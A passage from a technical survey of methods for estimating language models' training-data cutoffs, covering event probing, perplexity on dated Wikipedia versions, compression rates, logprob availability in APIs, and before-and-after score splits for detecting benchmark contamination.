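| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | 4 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 (reliable knowledge) | 3 months early |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
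| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month late |

Five of the measured cutoffs are early, one is exact and one is late. The gap is wider when the measured cutoffs are compared with the end of the training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives that date as July 2025, nine months after the measured cutoff.

The recall rate counts the outcomes a model gives even when they are wrong. The check against guessing covers the months before the cutoff as a whole, so it is a weak test of the last few, which determine the estimated date. Llama models' claimed knowledge tends to extend later than their actual knowledge, as Qian and colleagues found with Llama 3.3 70B. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B matches Meta's date exactly, but it may mark the end of the model's claimed knowledge rather than its actual knowledge, since the model's last break on LLMLagBench is three months earlier.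 The model's recalled direction was right in 68% of months. That figure may overstate its recall, because a model that always answered "up" would also beat 50% if the market rose in most months.

LLMLagBench and HindsightBench both place the end of Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge in June 2024, seven months before the January 2025 date Google gives. Refusals affect both tests, so they could make the same mistake, and their agreement is not strong confirmation. The model refused 99% of LLMLagBench's questions about later events. Post-training that taught it to decline such questions would produce the June 2024 date on both tests, even if its training data ran to January 2025.

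A full HindsightBench audit, which includes several other measurements, cost $19.30 for GPT-5.4-mini, $29.45 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least $115 for GPT-5.5. An outsider can afford to repeat the audit whenever a new version appears.

Jia also varied the settings. Moving the threshold between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the cutoff by at most one month for 9 of the 12 models, but by as much as nine months for Kimi-K2.6, whose answers rarely included an outcome even for old months. Doubling the number of answers to 40 changed none of the three cutoffs Jia rechecked by more than a month, but lowering the temperature to 0.3 or 0.7 changed one of them by four months. A measured cutoff should therefore be reported with its settings, and a difference of a month or two between models is weak evidence that their cutoffs differ.

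Researchers already use these estimates where developers give no date. Gao and colleagues took their December 2024 cutoff for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from Jia's audit. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they list about May 2025, based on DeepSeek's legal disclosure, although Jia measured July 2025.

### Why two rules give two dates

PELT and a threshold can give different cutoff dates for the same answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model correctly answers the following shares of questions about each month of 2025.

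| Month | January to June | July | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.8 each month | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold rule gives October, the last month above 0.1. For the changepoint rule, a segment's error is the sum of squared distances from its average. With one break, the best position is after June. The first segment then has an error of 0, and the second has an average of 0.183 and an error of 0.128. The next table compares this result with those for other numbers of breaks, with the breaks in their best positions.

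| Breaks | Best positions | Cost of fit | Total with β = 0.2 | Total with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.269 | 1.269 | 1.269 |
| 1 | After June | 0.128 | **0.328** | 0.178 |
| 2 | After June and October | 0.028 | 0.428 | **0.128** |
| 3 | After June, August and October | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.155 |

With the larger penalty, the fit with the lowest total has one break, after June, so this rule dates the model four months earlier than the threshold rule does. With the smaller penalty, the fit has a second break after October, which matches the threshold date. The model is the same in both cases, so two breaks don't necessarily mean two phases of training.

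The changepoint rule estimates when the model's good knowledge of events ends, while the threshold rule estimates when the last traces of it end and is more easily skewed by misleading results. If lucky guesses raised December's share to 0.15, the threshold date would move to December, but the changepoint would stay after June.

GPT-5's real scores on LLMLagBench have a similar shape. They fall from 1.46 in June 2024 to 0.91 in July, 0.51 in September and 0.03 in December, and PELT places breaks in June and October. OpenAI gives the cutoff as September 30, 2024. Using the last month with a score above 0.1 would put it in July 2025, because a few answers about that summer scored points. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, so those points more likely came from guesses or grading errors than from training data from the month before.

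Philipp Spohn launched CutoffBench, a public web tool, in 2025. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it generates questions automatically from sports results and financial data, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for a single transition from right to wrong answers. Automatic questions are easy to extend to new months and do not depend on anyone's choice of news stories. But a model may know much less about sports results and prices than about major news, and a tool that assumes one transition cannot show a gradual decline.

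### Knowledge sets a lower bound, but ignorance sets no upper bound

A correct answer is more informative than a missing one. Suppose the answer to a question first became public on a certain day and nobody could have guessed it earlier. If a model answers correctly without search or other outside help, its training data must include at least one item from that day or later, even if only a single post-training document. The data end date is therefore no earlier than that day.

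If a model does not correctly answer a question about an event, its training data may have ended before the event. The data may also have ended long afterward but included too few documents about the event for the model to learn the answer. Or the model may have learned the answer but failed to recall it or declined to give it. The release date is therefore the only upper bound on the training cutoff.

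xAI gives November 2024 as the cutoff for its model Grok 3, but the model averaged 1.03 on LLMLagBench questions about December 2024 and 0.11 on those about January 2025. If search was off, its training data very probably include items from December. xAI released the model on February 19, 2025, so the cutoff range runs from December 2024 to that date. The lower score for January makes a cutoff near the start of that range more likely, but the data could still include a few documents from January or February.

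Asking about events can also place the cutoff too early if a tester treats refusals and outdated answers as signs of missing data. OLMo 2's training data are public and run to about 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked it about the latest winners or holders of recurring titles. After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined to answer 54% of the questions, and only 25% of its responses were up to date for 2023.

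*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can recognize real citations, found a similar gap between training and recall. It lists Qwen3-235B's cutoff as June 2025, the latest of the nine non-Anthropic models in one comparison, yet the model's error rate on recent papers was close to the maximum. This is weaker evidence than the OLMo 2 result because the June date may be only an upper bound inferred from the model's release.

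Obscure facts make the difference between knowledge and ignorance especially clear. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 12 models, released from 2022 to 2026, about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university that has run since 2014. Li asked for the names of the challenges in each year and checked the answers against the official solutions. These models illustrate the range:

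| Model | Release | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | Wrong start year and an invented in-person final |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | The same invented challenges for nine different years |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 19 real challenges from 2023, and others from 2021 and 2022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About six real challenges a year for 2021 to 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | The right start year, but invented challenges |
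| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Mostly real challenges from 2018 to 2024, some under the wrong year |

Li says this knowledge appeared abruptly in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But those two models come from different companies, so the difference may reflect what data each company collected more than when it collected it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released more than a year later, still did not know the challenges.

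Only the successes help date a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list shows that its data include something written after the 2023 challenges became public. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not know about challenges from as early as 2018, but a tester who took that as an upper bound on its cutoff would be wrong by years.

Li's main study also helps explain why small models seem to have earlier training cutoffs than they do. On 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, models with more parameters answered more of the obscure ones correctly, and the relationship was regular enough for Li to estimate a model's size from its score. Two models with identical training data can therefore have different effective cutoffs, because the larger one retains more information about recent events that received little coverage.

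### When a correct answer misleads

The lower bound is reliable only if the model could not have guessed the answer. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions can be guessed. For example, a model asked who won a US Open semifinal between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The grader also makes mistakes. If a model is asked when George Foreman died and answers that he is still alive, the grader could give that plausible but wrong answer a high score.

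Models that guess freely keep scoring points on events after their training data end, so one correct answer is not enough to date a model. A version of Mistral Small 3.2 that had received further pretraining got full marks on 20 (7.9%) of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and partial credit on 10.7%, for an average score of about 0.27. The original Mistral Small 3.2 declined almost all questions about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong.

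Several correct answers are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a tester asks ten unrelated questions about a month, each with at most a 5% chance of a lucky guess. A model with no training data about that month would get four or more right about once in 1,000 attempts. If the tester searches through 12 months for such a result, the chance of finding one by luck rises to about 1.2%.

Live search is another risk. Jia warns that several interfaces introduced in 2026 turn on search or other tools by default, and ran all 15 models without them. A tester can check for search by including events from after the model's release. The weights cannot contain those answers, so a high score means the model is getting information from elsewhere. A low score shows how often the model guesses correctly and provides a baseline for earlier months.

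The text around a question can cause refusals as well. Llama's standard prompt format gives its cutoff as December 2023 just above the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B scored lower when the current date was decades before the stated cutoff. Changing the stated cutoff to the year 3000 reduced the drop to 39% of its original size in one comparison and 60% in another. The study used only 96 questions, so these figures are rough. A tester should record the whole prompt and keep its dates the same for every model.

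Models can also learn facts from text that other models wrote. xAI has said that the supplemental training of its Grok 4.6 used "data generated as late as June 2026", according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. Suppose one company's model can answer questions about an event in March 2026, and another company trains a new model on the first model's answers in April. The new model may also answer questions about the event, even though its developer collected no news from March. The lower bound is still valid, because the generated answers are training data from after the event. But correct answers about the event don't show that the new model's web data run to March or that it has learned much else about that month.

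Shared mistakes might be evidence of such copying. Li compared the wrong answers that different models gave to the same obscure questions. Grok 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both failed 56 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 23% of them. Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, both failed 37 and gave the same wrong answer to 3%. Li picked the first pair from thousands because its agreement was high, so chance may explain part of that agreement, and both models could have been trained on web pages containing the same mistakes. But two models that share sources, or are trained on each other's output, do not provide independent evidence about when an event entered the training data.

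## Finding which dated version of a text a model predicts best

Event probing can place a cutoff too early because a model may decline a question or fail to recall the answer. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al.) avoids both problems by scoring text instead of answers. It measures the model's perplexity on many dated versions of the same document. The model's effective cutoff for that source is the date of the version it predicts best.

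### How the method works

Wikipedia suits this method because its pages keep changing and the site stores every old version. Cheng and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions per page.
2. They ran a model over the first 512 tokens of each version and computed the perplexity.
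3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities and averaged the rest. This removes oddities, such as a page that an editor had briefly replaced with a redirect.
4. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1.

If P(m) is the average for month m, the rescaled value is

R(m) = (P(m) − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P),

and the effective cutoff is the month in which R(m) is 0.

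Suppose three versions of a page about a football club differ only in the manager's name. The scored text is four tokens long, with two tokens introducing the manager and two making up the name.

| Version | Probabilities of the four tokens | Perplexity | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.83 | 0.41 |
| January 2022 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| January 2023 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | 4.00 | 1 |

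The effective cutoff for this page is January 2022. The model gives the 2023 manager's name some probability, so it may have been trained on the newer page too, but it has learned the older one better.

Rescaling each model's averages to run from 0 to 1 lets researchers draw several models on one chart, since their raw perplexities are not comparable. It never changes which month is lowest, but it hides how far that month falls below the others. A model whose averages run from 10.0 to 10.1 gets the same range as one whose averages run from 8 to 12, so a tester should also look at the raw values. Cheng and colleagues warn that the low point is not always sharp and treat the cutoff as a spread of dates.

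### Checking the dates against open training data

Cheng and colleagues tested eight families of models whose training data is public or at least described, so they could compare each estimate with the data the developers used. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text and searched them for copies of each Wikipedia page. When a copy was at least 80% the same as some version of the page, they assigned it to the month of the closest version. If the method works, perplexity should be lowest on versions from the months with the most copies.

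It largely was. The table shows the results, with the months for FalconRW, OLMo and RedPajama as van Adrichem and colleagues report them.

| Model | Wikipedia text the developer included | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 copy, repeated three times | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None directly; web pages up to February 2023 | January 2020 |
| OLMo | Early 2023 copy | February or March 2020 |
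| LLaMA | August 2022 copy | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 copy | June 2019 |

The first three models were trained on the Pile, an open collection of 22 datasets, and the method found the right month for all three. For RedPajama, it gave a date almost four years earlier than the newest Wikipedia text in the data. That date is accurate for most of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data, but it would be wrong as an estimate of when the data ends.

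FalconRW's developers excluded all wikipedia.org pages from its training data, but the model's prediction error across dated versions of Wikipedia articles still had a clear low point. This happened because the crawl included copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites.

The estimates held up when the researchers varied model size and the number of pages. Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters had their lowest perplexity on versions from the same month, as did LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion, though the smaller models' curves were noisier. This is an advantage over event probing, which tends to give small models earlier cutoffs. The dates were also stable with 100 pages instead of 5,000, and became erratic only at 50.

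The team ran a second test on New York Times articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Newspapers rarely rewrite old articles, so the team compared different documents for each month and took a rise in perplexity as the sign of a cutoff. Perplexity rose in early 2020 for the models whose web data ended then. They could not extend the test to newer models because Common Crawl had removed the newspaper's articles over copyright.

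### Why the older versions win

Cheng and colleagues found two causes for the early dates. One is that new web crawls contain old pages. A Common Crawl dump from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, so a developer who adds the latest dump to update a model also adds a lot of outdated text. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents match versions from before 2023, even though the data includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

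The other cause is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, misses many copies. FalconRW's data has two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty with passages that differ only in their footnote numbers. C4, a web collection that several of the models used, kept two copies of Natalie Portman's biography because their line breaks differed. RedPajama's data contains the same text about Adam Sandler ten times. As a result, old versions often appear several times, while a page in the developer's own Wikipedia copy usually appears once.

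Pythia's developers also trained a version on deduplicated data, which allows a direct test. Deduplication removed the deliberate extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and with them the sharp low point at that month. The effective cutoff moved earlier. So the newest text sets the effective cutoff only if there is enough of it, and cleaning the data can make a model's knowledge older.

The paper's appendix also applies the method to Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, whose developers released the weights but not the training data. Gemma's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was roughly 2021, and those of Llama 2 and Mistral were much earlier. The team could not verify these results. Obtaining them also required the weights, so they don't show that the method works on a model available only through an API.

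### Larger errors on newer models

The method has done worse on newer models when researchers use it to date the entire training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it as the baseline for their verb-tense test. They took the published estimates for eight models and repeated the procedure on five newer models, whose data all ended in December 2023.

| Model | Estimate from Wikipedia versions | Months too early |
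|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 |

The average error is about four and a half years for these five models and six months for the five in the comparison that were trained on the Pile. The original set of Wikipedia versions stops in April 2023, which accounts for at most eight months of the error. A growing share of old web text in the training data would explain the rest, but van Adrichem and colleagues, unlike Cheng and colleagues, did not search the data for copies. The two small Llama 3.2 models also differ by 18 months, so size may matter more than it did for Pythia.

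All 13 estimates are too early. A date from this method is therefore a sign that the training data reach at least that far, but it does not show that a developer's later date is wrong.

### News articles date a model more sharply

News may work better than Wikipedia because a news article usually has no older versions that could also be in the training data. Some evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month before *Dated Data*. It measured how well 14 models predicted text from each month between January 2017 and November 2023, including BBC front-page stories and monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles.

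They used a compression rate instead of perplexity. A good predictor can also compress text, because an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. The rate compares the compressed size with the original:

compression rate = 100 × (total bits needed) / (8 × number of bytes in the text).

In the football example, the 2022 version has a total probability of 1/16 and needs 4 bits, while the 2023 version has a probability of 1/256 and needs 8. If each text is 20 bytes (160 bits) long, the rates are 4/160, or 2.5%, and 8/160, or 5%. Perplexity is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently, so dividing by bytes instead makes results from different models comparable.

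On BBC news, LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 did about equally well until early 2020. LLaMA, whose web data ended in 2020, then got rapidly worse. Llama 2 stayed level until September 2022, the cutoff its developer reports, and then worsened sharply. On Wikipedia, Llama 2 declined gradually, with no clear break at its cutoff. Li, Guo and colleagues already knew the cutoffs and were studying how performance changed after them, so they did not test whether the method could find an unknown cutoff. Their results still suggest that a tester with access to the weights should try news before Wikipedia.

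A change in the text itself can look like a change in the model's knowledge. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how many bits per character models needed to encode text published at different times before and after the models' release. BBC news became harder to predict over time, but newly collected Wikipedia text did not, probably because its subjects were old. When GPT-4o classified a sample, it labeled 98% of the Wikipedia items historical and 92% of the BBC items recent.

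Papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work, suddenly became easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happened because scientists had begun to write more like ChatGPT, whose traffic peaked that month. The timing is their main evidence, so other explanations are possible. The change could lead someone looking for the best-predicted month to choose one after a model's release.

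Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same text largely cancels out the effect of changes in writing style, which affect both models. For example, the scores of LLaMA and Llama 2 on BBC news separated only when LLaMA's data ran out. The reference model must have a later cutoff than the model being tested, and a tester would need to know that cutoff from another source.

Zhu and colleagues use a model's release date as its cutoff instead of estimating the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues point out that this assumes the latest possible cutoff. If the training data ended eight months before release, the method wrongly counts text from those eight months as text from before the cutoff.

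### Uncheatable Eval and text from July 2026

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) apply the compression rate only to new text, to compare base models (models without post-training) on material that is unlikely to be in their training data. For the September 2026 paper, they tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, divided equally among 14 categories such as news, fiction, computer code and scientific papers.

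Lower rates in this table mean better prediction. The results show why a good score on new text is poor evidence of a recent cutoff. All the text comes from one month, so the table does not measure how a model's performance changes with the age of the text.

| Model | Release year | News | Computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 7.99% | 7.79% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 8.03% | 7.47% |
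| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 8.60% | 6.76% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2026 | 8.25% | 6.52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 7.46% | 6.59% |

Llama 2 predicted the news of July 2026 better than either Qwen model, although its pretraining data ended in 2022. It did worse than both on computer science papers. This is probably because the developers chose different mixtures of text. Ranking the models' cutoffs by their news scores would put Llama 2's cutoff after those of models released almost three years later.

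Size has a large effect as well. Across all 80 models, the number of parameters alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in the overall rate. For a model with P billion parameters, Tan and colleagues fit

rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328,

which gives about 7.1% at 7 billion parameters and 6.5% at 30 billion. A tester who wants to date models this way therefore has to compare each model's scores across several months, as Li, Guo and colleagues did.

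Despite the name, Tan and colleagues do not claim that new text is certain to be clean, because cutoff information may be incomplete and a newly published document may repeat text that was already online. The July 2026 samples will become less useful as developers train new models on them, so the researchers plan to replace the samples regularly.

### Which closed models still return token probabilities

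These methods need token probabilities for a document that the tester supplies. Closed models return token probabilities only for their own output, if at all, and fewer models now do so.

OpenAI provides token probabilities only when the model's reasoning is switched off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of November 25, 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. The feature has been unreliable. According to the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got probabilities for the generated tokens from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned a server error when a user also asked for two or more alternative tokens.

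Google introduced the feature on its Vertex AI service in July 2025. It showed developers the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that it worked on Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. Another user, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

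Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. It lists requests for token probabilities as "Ignored", so a tester who makes one through this interface gets a normal answer without the probabilities and no error message.

### Working without the probabilities of a whole document

If a model returns alternatives for the next token, a tester could in principle score a document one token at a time by sending the text before each token, requesting one more token, and looking for the real one among the alternatives. Even a small version of the Wikipedia test, with 100 pages, 85 versions of each and 512 tokens per version, would take about 4.4 million requests. The real token would often be missing from the list, and a chatbot may start to answer the text instead of continuing it.

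Scoring only the places where versions differ takes much less computation. In the football example, the tester would send the text before the manager's name and compare the probabilities of the three names. If probabilities aren't available, the tester could ask for the continuation 100 times and count the names, which is usually enough to tell a name with a 40% chance from one with 20%. Post-training could change the counts, so a tester should first try the procedure on an open model with a known cutoff.

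For the verb-tense test, van Adrichem and colleagues found that five words (was, were, is, are and will) account for over 90% of the next-word probability after openings such as "In 2019 there". One request per tested year would therefore be enough on a closed model that returned the probabilities of those five words, though the accuracy they measured applies to models before post-training.

Testers can also ask a model about events instead of measuring how well it predicts text. Zhu and colleagues did this with closed models, asking them about future events and scoring them by how often they chose the right outcome.

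## Comparing scores on tasks published before and after a date

A tester who cannot get a closed model's token probabilities can still score its answers to tasks. In a release-date split, the tester compares the model's scores on tasks published before a certain date with its scores on tasks published after it. The tasks can be programming problems, exam questions, forecasts or anything else with a publication date and a checkable answer.

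If testers trust the developer's stated cutoff, they split the tasks at that date to test for contamination. A model that does much better on the older tasks may have seen them, or their solutions, in training. If testers do not know the cutoff, they try different dates and look for one after which scores fall sharply, which may be when the training data ended.

Comparing scores before and after a date gives weaker evidence of a model's cutoff than event probing does. A model cannot reliably name the winner of an unpredictable election held after its training data ended, but it may well solve a programming problem it has never seen. High scores on problems published in June therefore don't show that the training data reached June, and a model that solves nearly every problem, old or new, will show no drop in scores.

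### Why one split cannot serve both purposes

Suppose a developer gives no cutoff, and a model solves 60% of the programming problems published up to March 2025 but only 45% of later ones. A tester concludes from this drop that the training data ended in March 2025, then concludes from the same 15-point gap that contamination has inflated the older scores.

This reasoning is circular. The first conclusion depends on the assumption that the model did better on older problems because it had seen them, and the second is that assumption restated as a finding. If the organizers had started setting harder problems in April 2025, the scores would look the same and both conclusions would be wrong. The tester needs separate evidence for one of the conclusions, such as a cutoff date from the developer or results from event probing.

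Trying many dates also makes it easy to find a drop in scores by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any problem, and a tester uses 50 problems from each month for two years. Luck alone would typically produce at least one drop of nearly 20 percentage points from one month to the next. A tester who picks the largest drop should check that it appears at the same date in a second set of tasks.

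### GPT-4 on Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, turned this kind of informal check into the first large study of its type:

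1. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, and problems from 2001 to 2023 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code.
2. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program for each Codeforces problem and recorded the share of test cases it passed. For Project Euler, the models had to give the answer itself.
3. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often a model might have seen it in training.
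4. They split the problems at September 2021, the reported cutoff of both models, and fitted a regression to each side.

If p is the chance of passing a test case, the regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × GitHub presence.

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. Each extra unit of GitHub presence multiplies the odds by e^c, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means a problem's presence on GitHub makes no difference to the odds.

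| Model, on Codeforces | Odds ratio before the cutoff (95% interval) | Odds ratio after the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

The odds ratio of 1.045 applies to each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's mentions. If the logarithm is the natural one, a problem with 150 times as many mentions as another is about five units higher, so its odds of passing are 1.045 to the fifth power, or about 1.25, times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 55%.

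The result for GPT-4 is convincing because the two intervals are far apart. An odds ratio of 1.045 lies well outside the later interval, so the smaller sample after the cutoff (1,378 problems, compared with 6,738 before it) does not by itself explain why the link with GitHub vanished. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the intervals overlap, so the evidence for a change is much weaker. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been trained on more problems from after its cutoff than GPT-4 was. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's later interval includes 1, so chance would also explain the difference.

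This test is better than comparing average scores because harder problems after 2021 would lower the average, but would not obviously stop the model from finding widely copied problems easier than obscure ones. One weakness is that the researchers counted the Codeforces mentions in July 2023, when the newest problems had had little time to spread. A low count may therefore mean something different for those problems than for older ones.

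On Project Euler, the odds ratio for GPT-4 was 1.478 before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the 72 problems published after it, so a regression cannot estimate an odds ratio for that period. The failure could mean that the models had relied on memorized answers to the older problems, or that the new problems were too hard.

Codeforces changed over the period. The median input in the public test cases grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, while in the private cases it grew only from 21 to 27. After the cutoff, the models did better on the private cases than on the public ones, although programmers usually consider the private cases harder. Roberts and colleagues say that their method can roughly check a developer's stated cutoff, but that they cannot rule out a hidden factor that affects both a model's exposure to problems and its scores on them.

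### Questions that show no fall

Later studies did not always find that scores fell after the cutoff. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Li and Flanigan, who agreed with Roberts and colleagues and found that models were much more likely to beat a trivial baseline on datasets released before their cutoffs. But *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that code models sometimes did better on data from after their cutoffs.

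Zhang, Dev and colleagues present the most detailed challenge in *Test of Time* (2025, revised 2026). They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that need more than five steps of reasoning and have a single right answer. After filtering and manual checking, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained. Eight models answered them without web search.

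Scores rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the models' cutoffs, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. If the models had benefited from seeing the papers in training, their scores should have dropped. The rise was about 3.6 points in physics, where all eight models scored higher, and 0.8 in mathematics, where six did.

The interval is probably too narrow. It treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent, although all eight models answered the same questions. If the later questions were easier, all the models' scores would rise together. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, because the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones.

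They then made a different kind of question from the same sort of material by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract and asking models to fill in the blanks. They used 400 papers from their own dataset and the papers in RealMath, an earlier set of questions based on arXiv. The table shows the share of blanks that a judge model marked correct.

| Papers | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change in points |
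|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath | GPT-4o-mini | 33.86% | 30.03% | −3.83 |
| RealMath | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.14% | 42.89% | −5.25 |
| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.07% | 41.53% | −3.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own | o4-mini | 49.70% | 49.00% | −0.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.00% | 37.70% | −2.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own | Llama 4 Scout | 34.20% | 32.70% | −1.50 |

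All six scores fell, though Llama 4 Scout's rose slightly on a separate measure of overlapping words. The falls on the researchers' own papers are small. With 2,000 blanks split about evenly between the two periods, chance could produce a gap of about four points in either direction. The RealMath falls are stronger evidence, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is less clear than the signs in the table suggest.

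### Rewriting the same problems

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had found clear falls in scores. They had o4-mini change the wording, the names and the test values without changing the method of solution. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights in a list. Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o had fallen on the original problems, but the charts show no clear fall on the rewritten ones.

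Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the fall in scores is a fragile signal. The result also supports the view that contamination caused the original fall. If the later problems had simply been harder, they should have stayed harder after the rewriting, because they still needed the same algorithms. The fall disappeared when only the surface of the problems changed, which suggests that the models had learned the surface of the older ones.

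However, rewriting a task can change its difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' scores on original and paraphrased test questions. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending for a passage, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder for every model. Rewriting could therefore create or remove a drop in scores from old tasks to new ones, unless it affects both equally.

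Rewriting had less effect on questions about news. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events and rewrote them without changing the answer options.

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

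About two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's drop in score remained. This is unsurprising because a model needs information about an event to answer a question about it, however the question is worded. A drop on such questions shows where the model's knowledge ends and can occur even if no test items leaked.

### Tracing answers back to training papers

Zhang and colleagues used influence functions to see why the two kinds of question behave differently. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability of giving an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more in training. The method requires access to the model's weights and training data, so they used an open OLMo 2 model and 40 arXiv papers that were certainly in its data. For each paper, they wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question, then ranked 10,000 training documents by their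 influence on each answer.

The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. For the reasoning questions, it ranked first for only 7 and in the top three for 10. Part of this difference is expected because a fill-in-the-blank question quotes the abstract. Even so, 7 out of 40 is far above chance, since a random ranking would put the right paper first about once in 10,000 attempts. The papers had some influence on the reasoning questions, even though scores on questions of that kind showed no fall.

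### What a fall and its absence can show

If a model scores lower on tasks published after a trusted cutoff date, and those tasks are as difficult as the older ones, the drop is evidence that the model benefited from seeing the older tasks or something close to them. When the cutoff is unknown, the date of a sharp drop in scores shows when this benefit ended. That date is an effective cutoff for one kind of task, and the training data may extend months past it.

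If scores do not fall after the date, this shows only that the model gained no measurable advantage on questions in that form. Zhang and colleagues say it does not mean the data are clean. A model may have been trained on every paper in the test and still score no better on multi-step questions based on those papers than on others.

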